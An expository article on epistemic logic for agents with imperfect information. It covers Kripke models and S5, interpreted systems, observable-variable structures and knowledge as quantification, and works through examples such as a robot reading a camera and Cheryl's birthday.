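# Epistemic logic for agents with imperfect information

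## Possible worlds and the language of knowledge

Epistemic logic (from the Greek *episteme*, "knowledge") studies reasoning about knowledge. It covers what follows when someone knows or doesn't know a statement, and what one party can know about another's knowledge. Philosophers started the subject, and computer scientists, economists and AI researchers have since taken it up because they work with systems whose parts each have only some of the information. For example, a card player sees only one hand, and a program on a network receives only the messages that reach it. Logicians call any such party an agent, whether it is a person, a robot or a piece of software, and say that an agent has imperfect information when it can observe only part of the situation.

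An agent with imperfect information cannot tell which of several complete descriptions of the world is true. Logicians call each description a possible world, or a state, and say that an agent knows a statement when it is true in every state that the agent's information leaves open. *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), gives the example of someone walking through San Francisco on a sunny day with no news of the weather in London. It is sunny in San Francisco in every state open to the walker, but in London it is sunny in some and rainy in others. So the walker knows that it is sunny in San Francisco but does not know whether it is sunny in London. A reliable report of sun in London would rule out the states with rain there, and the walker would know more because fewer states remained.

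### What ordinary logic cannot express

Propositional logic, the ordinary logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if", builds compound statements whose truth depends only on the truth of their parts. For example, anyone who has the truth values of p and q can work out "p and not q". The truth of "Ann knows that p" depends on more than the truth of p, because if p is true, Ann may know it or may never have heard of it.

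In propositional logic, a new symbol k for the whole sentence "Ann knows that p" has no logical connection to p. So k can be true while p is false, which would mean that Ann "knows" a falsehood. Propositional logic would also need separate, unconnected symbols for "Bob knows that Ann does not know p", "Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann does not know p", and so on without end.

Even with a single agent, "not" can go before or after the knowledge operator K_a, and the meaning changes. The formula K_a p means "agent a knows that p", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". So ¬K_a p means that a does not know that p, while K_a ¬p means that a knows that p is false. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015) illustrate the difference in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* with variations on the law of excluded middle, "p or not p". The formula K_a p ∨ ¬K_a p is always true, since a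 either knows that p or doesn't, but K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p is true only when a knows whether p. The negation of this second formula, ¬K_a p ∧ ¬K_a ¬p (with ∧ for "and"), means that a does not know whether p, which propositional logic cannot express.

With two agents, each can know things about what the other knows. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Ann e-mails Bob the date of a dinner, and Bob reads the message that evening. He now knows the date and knows that Ann knows it. Ann has no evidence that Bob has opened the message, so she does not know that he knows the date. If Bob replies, Ann will learn that he knows, but he will be unsure whether she has read the reply. These situations differ in what Ann and Bob know about each other's knowledge, although the date of the dinner is the same.

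### The language

The formal language adds one operator per agent to propositional logic. It starts from a stock of basic facts, written p, q and so on, and a finite set of agents, and it has four rules for forming formulas, where φ stands for any formula already built:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | (φ ∧ φ) | K_a φ

Every basic fact is a formula. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ, and K_a φ for any agent a. The other connectives are abbreviations. φ ∨ ψ stands for ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), and φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ") stands for ¬φ ∨ ψ.

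Because the last rule applies to every formula, including one that already has a K in it, knowledge about knowledge comes for free. "Agent a knows that b does not know p" is K_a ¬K_b p. An example in *A Model for Knowledge* comes from the Watergate affair and concerns a burglary by McCord. Take the claim that Nixon knows that Dean knows that Nixon knows of the burglary. In the example, Dean cannot tell whether this claim is true. Most people lose the thread of this about halfway. With d for Dean, n for Nixon and p for the burglary, the claim about Nixon is K_n K_d K_n p, and Dean's uncertainty about it is

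¬K_d (K_n K_d K_n p) ∧ ¬K_d ¬(K_n K_d K_n p).

The formula ¬K_a ¬φ means that a does not know φ to be false, or that a considers φ possible. Logicians call it the dual of K_a φ, and many textbooks shorten it to M_a φ. Agent a knows φ if φ is true in all the states that a cannot rule out, and considers φ possible if φ is true in some of them.

### Models and truth

A grammar alone does not determine when a formula is true. For that one needs a Kripke model, which takes its name from the American logician Saul Kripke. A model M has three parts:

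- a non-empty set W of states;
- for each agent a, an indistinguishability relation ∼_a, where s ∼_a t means that a, when in state s, cannot tell it apart from state t;
- a valuation V, which records for every state which basic facts are true there.

The notation M, s ⊨ φ means that φ is true at state s of model M. The definition has one clause for each rule of the grammar:

- M, s ⊨ p if and only if V makes p true at s.
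- M, s ⊨ ¬φ if and only if φ is not true at s.
- M, s ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if and only if φ and ψ are both true at s.
- M, s ⊨ K_a φ if and only if M, t ⊨ φ for every state t with s ∼_a t.

The first three clauses are those of propositional logic and are evaluated within a single state. Only the clause for K_a involves other states, so the truth of K_a φ at s can depend on more than the facts at s. It follows from these clauses that ¬K_a ¬φ, which expresses possibility, is true at s if and only if φ is true in at least one state t with s ∼_a t.

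*A Model for Knowledge* points out that an agent who "cannot tell apart" s and t may understand that they are different situations but lack the information to settle which is the actual one. On this reading, ∼_a has to be an equivalence relation. A state is always indistinguishable from itself; if s is indistinguishable from t, then t is indistinguishable from s; and if a has the same information in s as in t, and the same in t as in u, then a has the same information in s as in u. The resulting logic is called S5.

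### Where the idea came from

G. H. von Wright proposed a formal treatment of knowledge in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka wrote the first book on it, *Knowledge and Belief*, in 1962. Hintikka analysed knowing as ruling out alternatives, which is the idea behind the clause for K_a. As Wang (2016) explains in *Beyond knowing that*, Hintikka was never happy with the phrase "possible worlds", because his alternatives could be partial descriptions of a world. He also did not require the relation between alternatives to be symmetric. Meanwhile, several logicians had been developing a possible-worlds semantics for necessity and possibility, which reached its present form in a 1963 paper by Kripke. Philosophers in the 1960s mostly argued about which principles of knowledge were correct, and mostly considered a single knower.

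In the 1980s, computer scientists took up the logic of knowledge to reason about systems with many agents. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, a paper whose first version dates from 1984, Halpern and Moses (1990) observed that designers of networks of communicating processors already talked about knowledge, saying, for example, that once the sender receives the acknowledgement, it knows that the packet has arrived and can discard it. The designers left such talk out of their formal proofs, and Halpern and Moses proposed to make it exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces the reading of ∼_a as indistinguishability back at least to a paper by Lehmann, also from 1984. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) applied the definition to machines, sensors and robots. On their account, a component knows a fact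 if the fact is true in every overall state of the system in which the component's local state is the same. They were explicit that this knowledge is external, meaning that the designer ascribes it to the component in order to reason about the system, and the component need not be able to answer questions based on it. Three decades after Hintikka's book, as Wooldridge wrote in a review of *Reasoning About Knowledge*, logics of this kind had become a standard tool in AI and theoretical computer science.

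### A robot, an operator and a camera

Suppose a robot is driving down a corridor while a human operator watches the corridor from a distance. Two facts matter: o, "an obstacle is ahead", and c, "the camera reports an obstacle". A state gives a value to each, with o first, 1 for true and 0 for false. The camera never misses an obstacle, but it can give false alarms. This rules out state 10, an obstacle with no report, and leaves three admissible states:

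- 00: the way is clear and the camera reports nothing;
- 01: the way is clear and the camera gives a false alarm;
- 11: an obstacle is ahead and the camera reports it.

The robot receives only the camera's report, so c is its only observable variable, meaning one whose current value it can see. It therefore cannot tell 01 from 11. The operator sees the corridor but has no access to the camera, so the operator cannot tell 00 from 01. The three states form a chain in which the operator's uncertainty links 00 to 01 and the robot's links 01 to 11. We write K_r for the robot's knowledge and K_h for the human operator's.

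In state 00, the robot considers only 00 possible, and the way is clear there, so K_r ¬o is true. The robot has never observed o. It infers ¬o from the camera's silence, because the camera never misses an obstacle. If state 10 were put back into the model, the robot would lose this knowledge, since silence would then be compatible with an obstacle. The operator considers both 00 and 01 possible, and the way is clear in both, so K_h ¬o is also true.

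At 00 the operator does not know that the robot knows the way is clear. For K_h K_r ¬o to be true there, K_r ¬o would have to be true at both 00 and 01. But at 01 the robot also considers 11 possible, where there is an obstacle, so K_r ¬o is false. For all the operator can tell, the camera has just given a false alarm and the robot is in doubt. The robot, however, does know that the operator knows. At 00 it considers only 00 possible, and the operator knows there that the way is clear, so K_r K_h ¬o is true. Both agents therefore know that the way is clear, but only the robot knows that the other knows it. This is enough to keep the clear path from being common knowledge, which requires that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

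At world 01, the robot considers both 01 and 11 possible, so it does not know whether there is an obstacle. The operator knows that the way is clear but does not know whether the robot knows this.

At 11 the robot has the same information as at 01, so it considers the same worlds possible. The operator considers only 11 possible. The operator knows that an obstacle is ahead and that the camera must be reporting it, and so knows that the robot, which has to allow for false alarms, does not know whether the obstacle is real. But the robot does not know that the operator knows this, because it considers 01 possible, and at 01 the operator would be unsure whether the robot knew.

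Economists do such calculations with sets of states, a method that goes back to Robert Aumann's work in 1976 and is the quickest for small examples. Each agent's relation divides W into cells of states that the agent cannot tell apart. The robot's cells are {00} and {01, 11}, and the operator's are {00, 01} and {11}. An agent knows a statement at exactly those states whose cell lies entirely inside the set where the statement is true. The statement ¬o is true in {00, 01}. The only robot cell inside that set is {00}, so K_r ¬o is true at 00 alone. No operator cell fits inside {00}, so K_h K_r ¬o is true nowhere, which means the operator never knows that the robot knows the way to be clear.

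A model must sometimes keep a state that every agent can rule out. At 00 both agents know that there is no obstacle, so both can rule out 11. The model still needs 11 because the operator considers it possible that the robot considers it possible. If 11 were removed, the robot at 01 would have only 01 left and would know that the way is clear, so the operator at 00 would come to know that the robot knows. *A Model for Knowledge* makes the same point with a game in which two players each hold one of three cards. A player who holds card A can rule out the deal in which the player has B, the opponent has C and A lies face down. The model still needs that deal, because the opponent may hold C as far as the player knows, and an opponent with C would consider the deal possible.

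States 00 and 01 must also stay separate, even though o is false in both, because the robot knows that the way is clear in one and not in the other. Propositional logic fails here because the truth value of o alone does not determine the truth value of K_r ¬o. In this particular model, K_r ¬o is true exactly where c is false, but that depends on the camera and would not hold if the camera could miss obstacles. Two states can also agree on every basic fact and still differ in what someone knows. In an example by van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Bob is running late for an interview with Alice and leaves a message asking a friend to warn her. Whether or not the warning gets through, Alice is on time and Bob is late. The model needs one state where Alice has heard and another where she hasn't, because Bob cannot tell which is actual.

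### Knowing that and knowing whether

An agent knows whether φ if it knows that φ or knows that not φ. We abbreviate K_a φ ∨ K_a ¬φ as Kw_a φ. The table evaluates formulas of both kinds in the three states.

| Formula | Reading | 00 | 01 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K_r o | the robot knows that there is an obstacle | false | false | false |
| K_r ¬o | the robot knows that there is none | true | false | false |
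| Kw_r o | the robot knows whether there is one | true | false | false |
| Kw_h o | the operator knows whether there is one | true | true | true |
| K_h ¬K_r o | the operator knows that the robot does not know that there is one | true | true | true |
| K_h ¬Kw_r o | the operator knows that the robot does not know whether there is one | false | false | true |
| K_r Kw_h o | the robot knows that the operator knows whether there is one | true | true | true |

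K_r o is false everywhere, since whenever there is an obstacle the robot also considers a false alarm possible. Its negation ¬K_r o is therefore true everywhere, including at 00, where the robot knows that the way is clear. In English, "the robot does not know that there is an obstacle" suggests that there is one, but the formula does not imply this. The formula for the robot not knowing whether there is an obstacle is ¬Kw_r o. The difference also matters under K_h, since K_h ¬K_r o is true in all three states and so does not distinguish them, while K_h ¬Kw_r o is true only at 11.

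The bottom row is the most useful in practice. At 01 and 11, the robot does not know whether there is an obstacle, but it knows that the operator knows. It does not know which answer the operator would give, since K_r K_h o and K_r K_h ¬o are both false in those states. If the operator is reliable, though, the robot can find out by asking.

Wang surveys the rules for knowing whether, which differ from those for knowing that. Knowing whether φ is equivalent to knowing whether ¬φ, but an agent cannot know both that φ and that ¬φ. An agent who knows that an implication and its antecedent are true also knows that its consequent is true. At 11, for example, the operator knows that o and that o → c, and so knows that c without seeing the camera. The same inference fails for knowing whether. At 00 the operator knows whether o → c (it is true, because the camera misses nothing) and whether o (it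 is false), but does not know whether the camera is reporting anything.

A different pair of answers is always enough to settle the question. In Wang's example, a student wants to know whether he passed an exam but would rather not ask directly. He asks the teacher whether it is true that he or a certain classmate passed, and then whether it is true that he passed if the classmate did. He passed if both answers are yes and failed if either is no.

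## Defining what an agent cannot tell apart by the variables it observes

A Kripke model includes an indistinguishability relation for each agent, but the definition does not specify where that relation comes from, so the modeller stipulates it. In the corridor example, the robot's relation linked states 01 and 11 because the robot receives only the camera's report. A modeller could instead link 00 and 11 for the robot and leave 01 on its own, and this would still be a correct Kripke model. But no robot that sees the camera's report could have that relation, since the camera reports nothing in 00 and an obstacle in 11.

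Such a mistake is easy to spot in a model with three states, but a network protocol can have millions, so the modeller needs a rule that derives the relation from a description of the system. Rajaona, Boureanu and colleagues name two such rules in *Program Semantics and Verification Technique for AI-centred Programs*. One gives each agent a private share of the overall state, and the other lists the variables each agent can see.

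### Local states

The computer scientists who took up epistemic logic in the 1980s wanted models that referred to the actual states of a computation, and several independently developed what they called interpreted systems. Lomuscio and Penczek credit the idea to Parikh and Ramanujam, Halpern and Moses, and Rosenschein, and its popularity to the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (*Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic*, 2015).

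An interpreted system puts the overall state together from parts. Each agent has a set of possible local states, and so does the environment, which stands for everything outside the agents. A global state is a list with one local state for each agent and one for the environment. If l_a(g) is agent a's local state in the global state g, then

g ∼_a g′ if and only if l_a(g) = l_a(g′).

An agent's local state also limits what it can do, because the agent follows a protocol that assigns a set of available actions to each local state. The agent therefore has the same actions available in any two global states it cannot tell apart. The agents' actions, together with the environment's, take the system from one global state to the next, and the model contains only the global states reachable from the system's starting point. The set of states and the relations therefore follow from an engineer's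 description of the parts and how they behave.

In one of Lomuscio and Penczek's examples, several trains share a tunnel and a controller operates the signals. A train's local state is "away", "waiting" or "in the tunnel", and the controller's is "green" or "red". Two trains and a controller have 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations of local states, but if everything works, the system never reaches one with both trains in the tunnel. Train 1's local state contains nothing about train 2. Even so, when train 1 is in the tunnel, it knows that train 2 is not, because train 2 is outside the tunnel in every reachable global state where train 1 is inside. When train 1 is outside, it does not know whether train 2 is inside.

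### Observable variables

Interpreted systems leave open what a local state consists of. In the observable-variable approach, a state is an assignment of a value to every variable, and each agent a has a set O_a of variables whose current values it can see. Two states are indistinguishable to a when they agree on all of these variables:

s ∼_a t if and only if s(x) = t(x) for every variable x in O_a.

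In the corridor, the robot observes c and the operator observes o, so O_r = {c} and O_h = {o}. These sets give exactly the links in the original example. They rule out the mistaken link between 00 and 11 because c has different values in those states.

Versions of this definition appear under several names. In *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge*, Su, Sattar and colleagues (2014) call the combination of variables, constraints and observable sets a knowledge structure. In *Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking using Conditional Independence*, van der Meyden (2016) uses the term epistemic variable structure for a set of variables, a set of admissible assignments to them (our W) and a set O_a for each agent. Both papers use variables that are true or false, but the definition works for any values. Rajaona and colleagues apply it to programs whose variables can hold numbers or text.

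The observable-variable approach is closely related to interpreted systems. Su and colleagues define an agent's local state as the part of the state made up of its observable variables. Conversely, one can turn any local state into a variable by giving each agent a variable that only it sees and whose value is its local state. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) covers both approaches with an observation function, which gives what the agent observes in each state. The agent cannot tell two states apart when the function has the same value in both.

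A relation defined this way is always an equivalence relation, because it holds exactly when two states agree on every variable in O_a. For example, it is transitive because if s(x) = t(x) and t(x) = u(x) for every x in O_a, then s(x) = u(x). The modeller therefore gets the logic S5 without further checks. An agent also always knows whether each of its observable variables is true, since the variable has the same value throughout an equivalence class.

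Giving an agent more observable variables can only split its cells. Suppose agent a's set of observable variables grows from O_a to O_a′. Two states that agree on all of O_a′ also agree on all of O_a, so each new cell lies inside an old one. An agent that observes no variables has W as its only cell and knows only what is true in every admissible state. If it observes every variable, each state is its own cell and the agent knows everything that is true.

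Observing an extra variable does not always split a cell. If a warning light is on exactly when the camera reports an obstacle, a robot that sees both the light and the report has the same cells as one that sees only the report.

As an agent's cells shrink, it keeps all its knowledge of basic facts and may gain more, but knowledge about ignorance can be lost. Suppose the robot gets a second sensor that shows o directly, so that O_r = {o, c}. Its cell {01, 11} splits in two, and the robot now always knows whether there is an obstacle. At 11, the operator used to know that the robot did not know this. The operator sees exactly what it saw before but has lost this knowledge, because the robot is no longer ignorant.

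### Knowledge as a quantifier

Observable variables also give a way to calculate what an agent knows without drawing the model. Let θ be a formula that is true in exactly the admissible states, such as o → c for the corridor, and let N_a be the set of variables that a does not see. To get all the states that a cannot tell apart from s, keep the values that s gives to the variables in O_a and vary the values of those in N_a in every way that θ allows. Agent a knows φ at s when φ is true in all of the resulting states. So in every admissible state, K_a φ has the same truth value as

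∀N_a (θ → φ),

which reads "for all values of the variables that a does not see, if the constraint holds, then φ".

The quantifier does not take us beyond propositional logic as long as the variables are true or false. The formula ∀x φ is then short for a conjunction of two copies of φ, one with x replaced by ⊤ ("true") and one with x replaced by ⊥ ("false"). For the robot, N_r = {o}, and the calculation for "the robot knows that the way is clear" is as follows:

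K_r ¬o
= ∀o ((o → c) → ¬o)
= ((⊤ → c) → ⊥) ∧ ((⊥ → c) → ⊤)
= (c → ⊥) ∧ ⊤
= ¬c

The first half of the conjunction covers the case with an obstacle. The constraint allows that case only if c is true, so this half is true exactly when the camera reports nothing. The second half covers the case without an obstacle and is always true, because ¬o is true in that case. So the robot knows that the way is clear exactly when the camera reports nothing.

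The same steps for "the robot knows that there is an obstacle" give

K_r o = ((⊤ → c) → ⊤) ∧ ((⊥ → c) → ⊥) = ⊤ ∧ ⊥ = ⊥.

This matches the earlier table, where K_r o is false in every state.

For knowledge about knowledge, one works from the inside out. To find out when the operator knows that the robot knows the way is clear, replace K_r ¬o by ¬c and then quantify over c, the variable that the operator does not see:

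K_h K_r ¬o
= ∀c ((o → c) → ¬c)
= ((o → ⊤) → ⊥) ∧ ((o → ⊥) → ⊤)
= ⊥

This agrees with the earlier result that K_h K_r ¬o is true nowhere. The operator knows that the robot does *not* know that the way is clear when K_h c is true. Since K_h c is equivalent to o, the operator knows this exactly when there is an obstacle.

The constraint must be inside the quantifier. If we wrote θ → ∀o ¬o instead, the quantifier would range over both values of o regardless of the camera. Then ∀o ¬o would be false, and the robot would never know that the way is clear, even when the camera is silent.

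Van Benthem, van Eijck and colleagues (2016) prove in *Symbolic Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that the method works for every formula of the language, however deeply the knowledge operators are nested. They remark that the theorem seems to explain the knowledge operators away, since it replaces each formula containing them with a propositional one. But the replacement is valid only within one structure. For example, ¬c can replace K_r ¬o only if the camera never misses an obstacle.

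Su and colleagues show that, for any propositional φ, the result of calculating K_a φ is the weakest sufficient condition for φ that one can state in a's observable variables. "Sufficient" means that, given the constraint, the condition guarantees φ. "Weakest" means that every other sufficient condition on those variables implies it. For the robot and ¬o, this condition is ¬c. Similarly, ¬K_a ¬φ, which means that a considers φ possible, is the strongest condition on a's observable variables that must hold whenever φ does. For the robot and o, this condition is c, so the robot considers an obstacle possible exactly when the camera reports one.

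### How the constraint gives knowledge of unseen variables

The robot can draw conclusions about o only because the constraint excludes some assignments. In the table, O_r = {c} throughout and only the constraint varies.

| Constraint | Camera | Admissible states | Robot knows there is an obstacle | Robot knows the way is clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | reports are unrelated to obstacles | 4 | never | never |
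| o → c | never misses an obstacle | 3 | never | when c is false |
| c → o | never gives a false alarm | 3 | when c is true | never |
| o ↔ c | never errs | 2 | when c is true | when c is false |

The robot observes the same variable in every row, but what it knows about obstacles ranges from nothing to everything. An agent's knowledge therefore depends on both the variables it observes and the set W of admissible assignments. When every assignment is admissible, as in the first row, the logic has special laws that can fail once constraints rule out some assignments.

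*Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) calls the missing assignments gaps and traces correlations between variables to them. One such correlation is functional dependence. A variable y depends on a set of variables X if any two states that agree on X also agree on y. If X is O_a, this means that in every admissible state, a knows whether y is true. In the table, o depends on c only in the last row. In the two rows above it, one value of c determines o and the other does not. In *A Simple Logic of Functional Dependence*, Baltag and van Benthem (2021) built a logic for such statements that treats quantifiers as modal operators, so the correspondence between knowledge and quantification is useful in both directions.

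At the opposite extreme from dependence, an agent's observations give it no information about a variable. Van der Meyden's *Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking Using Conditional Independence (Extended Abstract)* (2017) defines this independence. In the simplest case, x is independent of what a sees if, for any two admissible states u and v, some admissible state has u's value for x and v's values for everything in O_a. Every cell of a then contains every value that x can take, so a never knows whether x is true unless x has the same value throughout W. The corridor fails this test because u = 11 and v = 00 would require a state with an obstacle and a silent camera, and the constraint excludes that state, 10.

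Su and colleagues have a longer example, in which Alice sends Bob a message and Bob acknowledges it. There are four variables, one for each event: Alice sends the message, Bob receives it, Bob sends the acknowledgement, and Alice receives the acknowledgement. Each event after the first requires the one before it. Of the 16 assignments this leaves only five, which we can number 0 to 4 by how many of the events have happened. Alice sees the first and last events and Bob sees the middle two, so their cells are:

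- Alice: {0}, {1, 2, 3}, {4}
- Bob: {0, 1}, {2}, {3, 4}

Bob has received the message in states 2, 3 and 4. Alice's only cell inside that set is {4}, so she knows that he has received it exactly when she has the acknowledgement. As soon as the message arrives, Bob knows that Alice sent it. But he never knows that his acknowledgement has reached her, because it has done so only in state 4, which he cannot tell from state 3. Without the constraint, neither would ever know anything about what the other sees.

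A constraint can also be a plain list. *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2022) uses the Cheryl's birthday puzzle as a test case. Cheryl names ten possible dates: May 15, 16 and 19; June 17 and 18; July 14 and 16; and August 14, 15 and 17. She then tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day, so each of them observes one of the two variables, and W contains the ten dates. Albert begins by saying that he does not know the date but knows that Bernard does not know it either.

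Bernard would know the date if the day were 18 or 19, because each appears only once on the list. For Albert to know that Bernard does not know, the list must give neither day for his month, so the month must be July or August. Albert has not seen the day, so he can infer Bernard's ignorance only from the list. Belardinelli and colleagues use the same quantifier rule here as in the corridor, with variables that range over whole numbers. The rule is part of their method for checking programs.

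Van Benthem and colleagues point out that the constraint is true in every state of the model, which makes it common knowledge among all the agents. In the corridor, the robot and the operator therefore have common knowledge that the camera never misses an obstacle. This is a strong assumption, and a modeller who writes o → c only to describe the camera can easily make it by accident.

To drop the assumption, let d mean that the lens is dirty, and suppose that the camera is sure to detect obstacles only when the lens is clean. The constraint becomes ¬d → (o → c). If the robot sees only c, then quantifying over both o and d gives K_r ¬o = ⊥, so the robot never knows that the way is clear. This holds even when the lens is clean and the camera works, since the robot cannot rule out that the lens is dirty. If the robot can also see d, then K_r ¬o = ¬c ∧ ¬d, so it knows that the way is clear when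 the camera reports no obstacle and the lens is clean.

A false constraint does more damage. Suppose the modeller assumes o → c, but the real camera sometimes misses an obstacle. When it does, the actual situation is 10, which is not in the model. The robot observes the same thing as in 00, where, according to the model, it knows the way is clear. Whatever an agent knows within the model is true there, but anyone who applies this result to the real robot will conclude that it knows something false. The error is in the choice of W, so checking the formulas more carefully would not uncover it.

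### Can observable variables represent every model?

Some Kripke models do not fit the definition as they stand. Suppose a guard watches a lamp that lights up when at least one of two doors is open. Let p and q say that the first and the second door are open. The guard can tell 00 (both doors closed) from the other three states but cannot tell those three apart. No choice of observable variables from p and q gives these two cells. Observing neither variable gives one cell, observing one gives two cells of two states each, and observing both gives four cells. If a state is just an assignment, the definition also cannot represent two states that agree on every basic fact but differ in what someone knows, as with Bob's message to Alice about being late, because two states with the same assignment are the same state.

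Adding variables solves both problems. In the guard example, we can add a variable for the lamp, constrain it to be true exactly when p ∨ q is, and make it the only variable the guard observes. More generally, van der Meyden proves that for every finite Kripke model whose relations are equivalence relations, there is an epistemic variable structure, possibly with extra variables, that makes the same formulas over the original variables true. Su et al. and van Benthem et al. prove versions of this result.

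Van der Meyden's construction adds two kinds of variable:

- for each agent and each of its cells, a variable meaning "the current state is in this cell";
- for each state, a variable meaning "this is the current state".

Each original state becomes a longer assignment that keeps the old values and gives each new variable the value its meaning requires. W consists of exactly these longer assignments. Each agent observes the variables for its own cells.

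Two different states differ on the variables that name them, so they do not merge into one. If agent a cannot tell s from t in the original model, the two lie in the same cell and therefore agree on all of a's cell variables. Conversely, if s and t agree on all of a's cell variables, then the variable for t's cell is true at s as well as at t, so s lies in that cell too. The new relation therefore links the same pairs of states as the old one. The basic facts have not changed either, so every formula about them keeps its truth value.

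Van der Meyden notes that numbering the cells in binary takes fewer variables than this construction, and van Benthem and colleagues give the details. An agent with k cells needs log₂ k new variables, rounded up. The variables that name states are unnecessary, because two states with the same basic facts and the same cell for every agent satisfy the same formulas and can be merged. For a model with 1,000 states and two agents with 100 cells each, van der Meyden's simple construction adds 1,200 variables and the binary one adds 14.

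Van Benthem and colleagues give an example with three states. The fact p is true in w₁ and w₂ and false in w₃. Agent 1 cannot tell any of the states apart. Agent 2 can tell w₁ from the other two but cannot tell w₂ from w₃, so it knows that p in w₁ but not in w₂, although the basic facts are the same in both. Agent 1 needs no variable because it has only one cell, while agent 2 has two cells and needs one variable, q, which is true only in w₁. The constraint is q → p. One could read q as "agent 2 has received proof of p", which would explain why q is never true without p.

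The constraint, like the extra variables, adds to the size of the representation. It has to be true in exactly the right assignments, and writing it directly takes a separate clause for every state of the original model. Van Benthem and colleagues store it as a binary decision diagram, a graph that represents a truth table and merges its repeated parts. The diagram is often compact, but in the worst case its size is exponential in the number of variables.

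In *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking*, Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues (2025) recommend describing the system in variables from the start instead of building a Kripke model and translating it. The description can be exponentially smaller than the Kripke model, although checking a formula then takes more work relative to the size of the description. In a standard puzzle, for example, each of 40 children may have mud on their forehead, and each sees every forehead but their own. The Kripke model has 2⁴⁰ states, more than a trillion, while the description in variables needs only 40 variables and, for each child, a list of the 39 that the child can see.

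The theorem covers only equivalence relations, so observable variables cannot represent an agent with false beliefs, such as an operator who wrongly trusts a faulty camera. For such agents, van Benthem and colleagues replace the set O_a with a formula that compares two states. It uses two copies of every variable, one for the actual state and one for a state the agent considers possible. For an agent with observable variables, the formula requires only that both copies of each observable variable have the same value, but other formulas can describe any relation between states.

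The representation theorem does not by itself explain where an agent's relation comes from. Van der Meyden's construction defines the new variables from cells that are already stipulated, and "the current state is in this cell" need not correspond to anything a sensor could detect. A description in terms of observable variables explains where the relation comes from only when the agent really has access to those variables, as with the camera's report or the guard's lamp.

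## What agents know about what other agents can see

The sets O_a are the same in every state of the model. In the corridor, the robot observes c in all three states. It therefore knows in each state whether c is true, so it is common knowledge that the robot knows this. Fixed sets, like constraints, can give the agents common knowledge that the modeller did not intend, in this case about who sees which variable.

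In many systems this does no harm. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes on monitoring systems as they run, gives an example with a bit h that neither of two agents can see. The system always sends a signal r, and one step later it sends a signal s only if h is 1. Agent a sees r and agent b sees s. After the third step b knows whether h is 1, and a knows that b knows, although a has learned nothing about h. Agent a works this out because it knows how the system behaves and which signal b can see.

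Suppose that Ann (a) has read the result of a medical test and that Bob (b) may or may not have access to the file. Let p mean "the result is positive", so Ann observes p. If we put p in Bob's set O_b, Ann knows that Bob knows the result. If we leave it out, and he has no other source of information, she knows that he doesn't. Neither choice represents the case where Ann is unsure whether Bob has access.

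### When every assignment is admissible

Van der Hoek, Troquard and Wooldridge (2011), in *Knowledge and Control*, studied fixed observation without any constraint on the states. Their models define indistinguishability by observable variables, and with n variables all 2ⁿ assignments are admissible. (The models also specify which agent can set each variable, which matters for questions about ability.)

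The formula sees(a, p) is short for K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p, which is the same as Kw_a p. The name fits because, in these models, an agent knows whether p exactly when it observes p. If p is not in O_a, agent a cannot tell the difference when we change only the value of p. With added constraints, an agent can know whether p without observing it, as when the robot infers that the way is clear because the camera sends no signal.

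Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that every formula is equivalent to a disjunction of "full descriptions". A full description lists which variables are true, which agent controls each one and which agents see it. Leaving control aside, one variable and two agents give eight full descriptions, and K_a K_b p is equivalent to just one of them:

p ∧ sees(a, p) ∧ sees(b, p)

Van der Hoek and colleagues use this normal form to prove that their axioms are enough to derive every valid formula. The form is less useful for calculation, because three variables and two agents already give 512 full descriptions.

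They also show that model checking and satisfiability are both PSPACE-complete. Model checking means deciding whether a formula is true in a given model at a given assignment, and satisfiability means deciding whether any model makes it true. An algorithm can solve a PSPACE problem with memory that grows polynomially with the input, though it may take a very long time. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in this class. Model checking is hard here because the input lists variables, not states. The algorithm may have to go through all 2ⁿ assignments to the n variables, but it can do so one at a time and reuse the memory. For satisfiability, it can try every small model in the same way, with at most one more agent than appears in the formula.

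### Two special laws

Two laws hold in this logic but not in S5 generally. The visibility law is that every agent b knows whether a sees p:

sees(a, p) → K_b sees(a, p)
¬sees(a, p) → K_b ¬sees(a, p)

This law holds because the truth of sees(a, p) depends only on O_a, which is the same at every assignment. Applying the law repeatedly for all agents shows that who sees what is common knowledge. The corridor example shows that S5 has no such law for knowing whether something is true. The operator cannot distinguish state 00, where the robot knows whether there is an obstacle, from state 01, where it doesn't.

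The disjunction law concerns two distinct variables p and q:

K_a (p ∨ q) ↔ (K_a p ∨ K_a q)

If a knows p or knows q, then a knows that p ∨ q, as in any epistemic logic. Here the converse also holds when p and q are different variables. Suppose that a knows neither p nor q. Then a either sees that p is false or doesn't see p and has to allow for its being false, and the same goes for q. Since every combination of values is admissible, some assignment that a considers possible makes both false, so a does not know that p ∨ q. *A Simple Account of Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (Cooper, Herzig and colleagues, 2016) gives the intuition that an agent who finds out that p or q is true by looking at them also finds out which one is true.

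The disjunction law fails if we replace q by ¬p. Every agent knows that p ∨ ¬p, but an agent who doesn't see p knows neither p nor ¬p. The proof fails at the step that requires both disjuncts to be false together. So the law holds for variables but not for arbitrary formulas, whereas the principles of S5 still hold when any formula replaces a variable.

An agent can also know a disjunction of distinct variables without knowing either one when W leaves out some assignments. Suppose W contains only the three states in which p ∨ q is true. An agent who sees neither variable then knows p ∨ q but neither p nor q. The guard who watches a lamp wired to two doors is in this position whenever the lamp is on.

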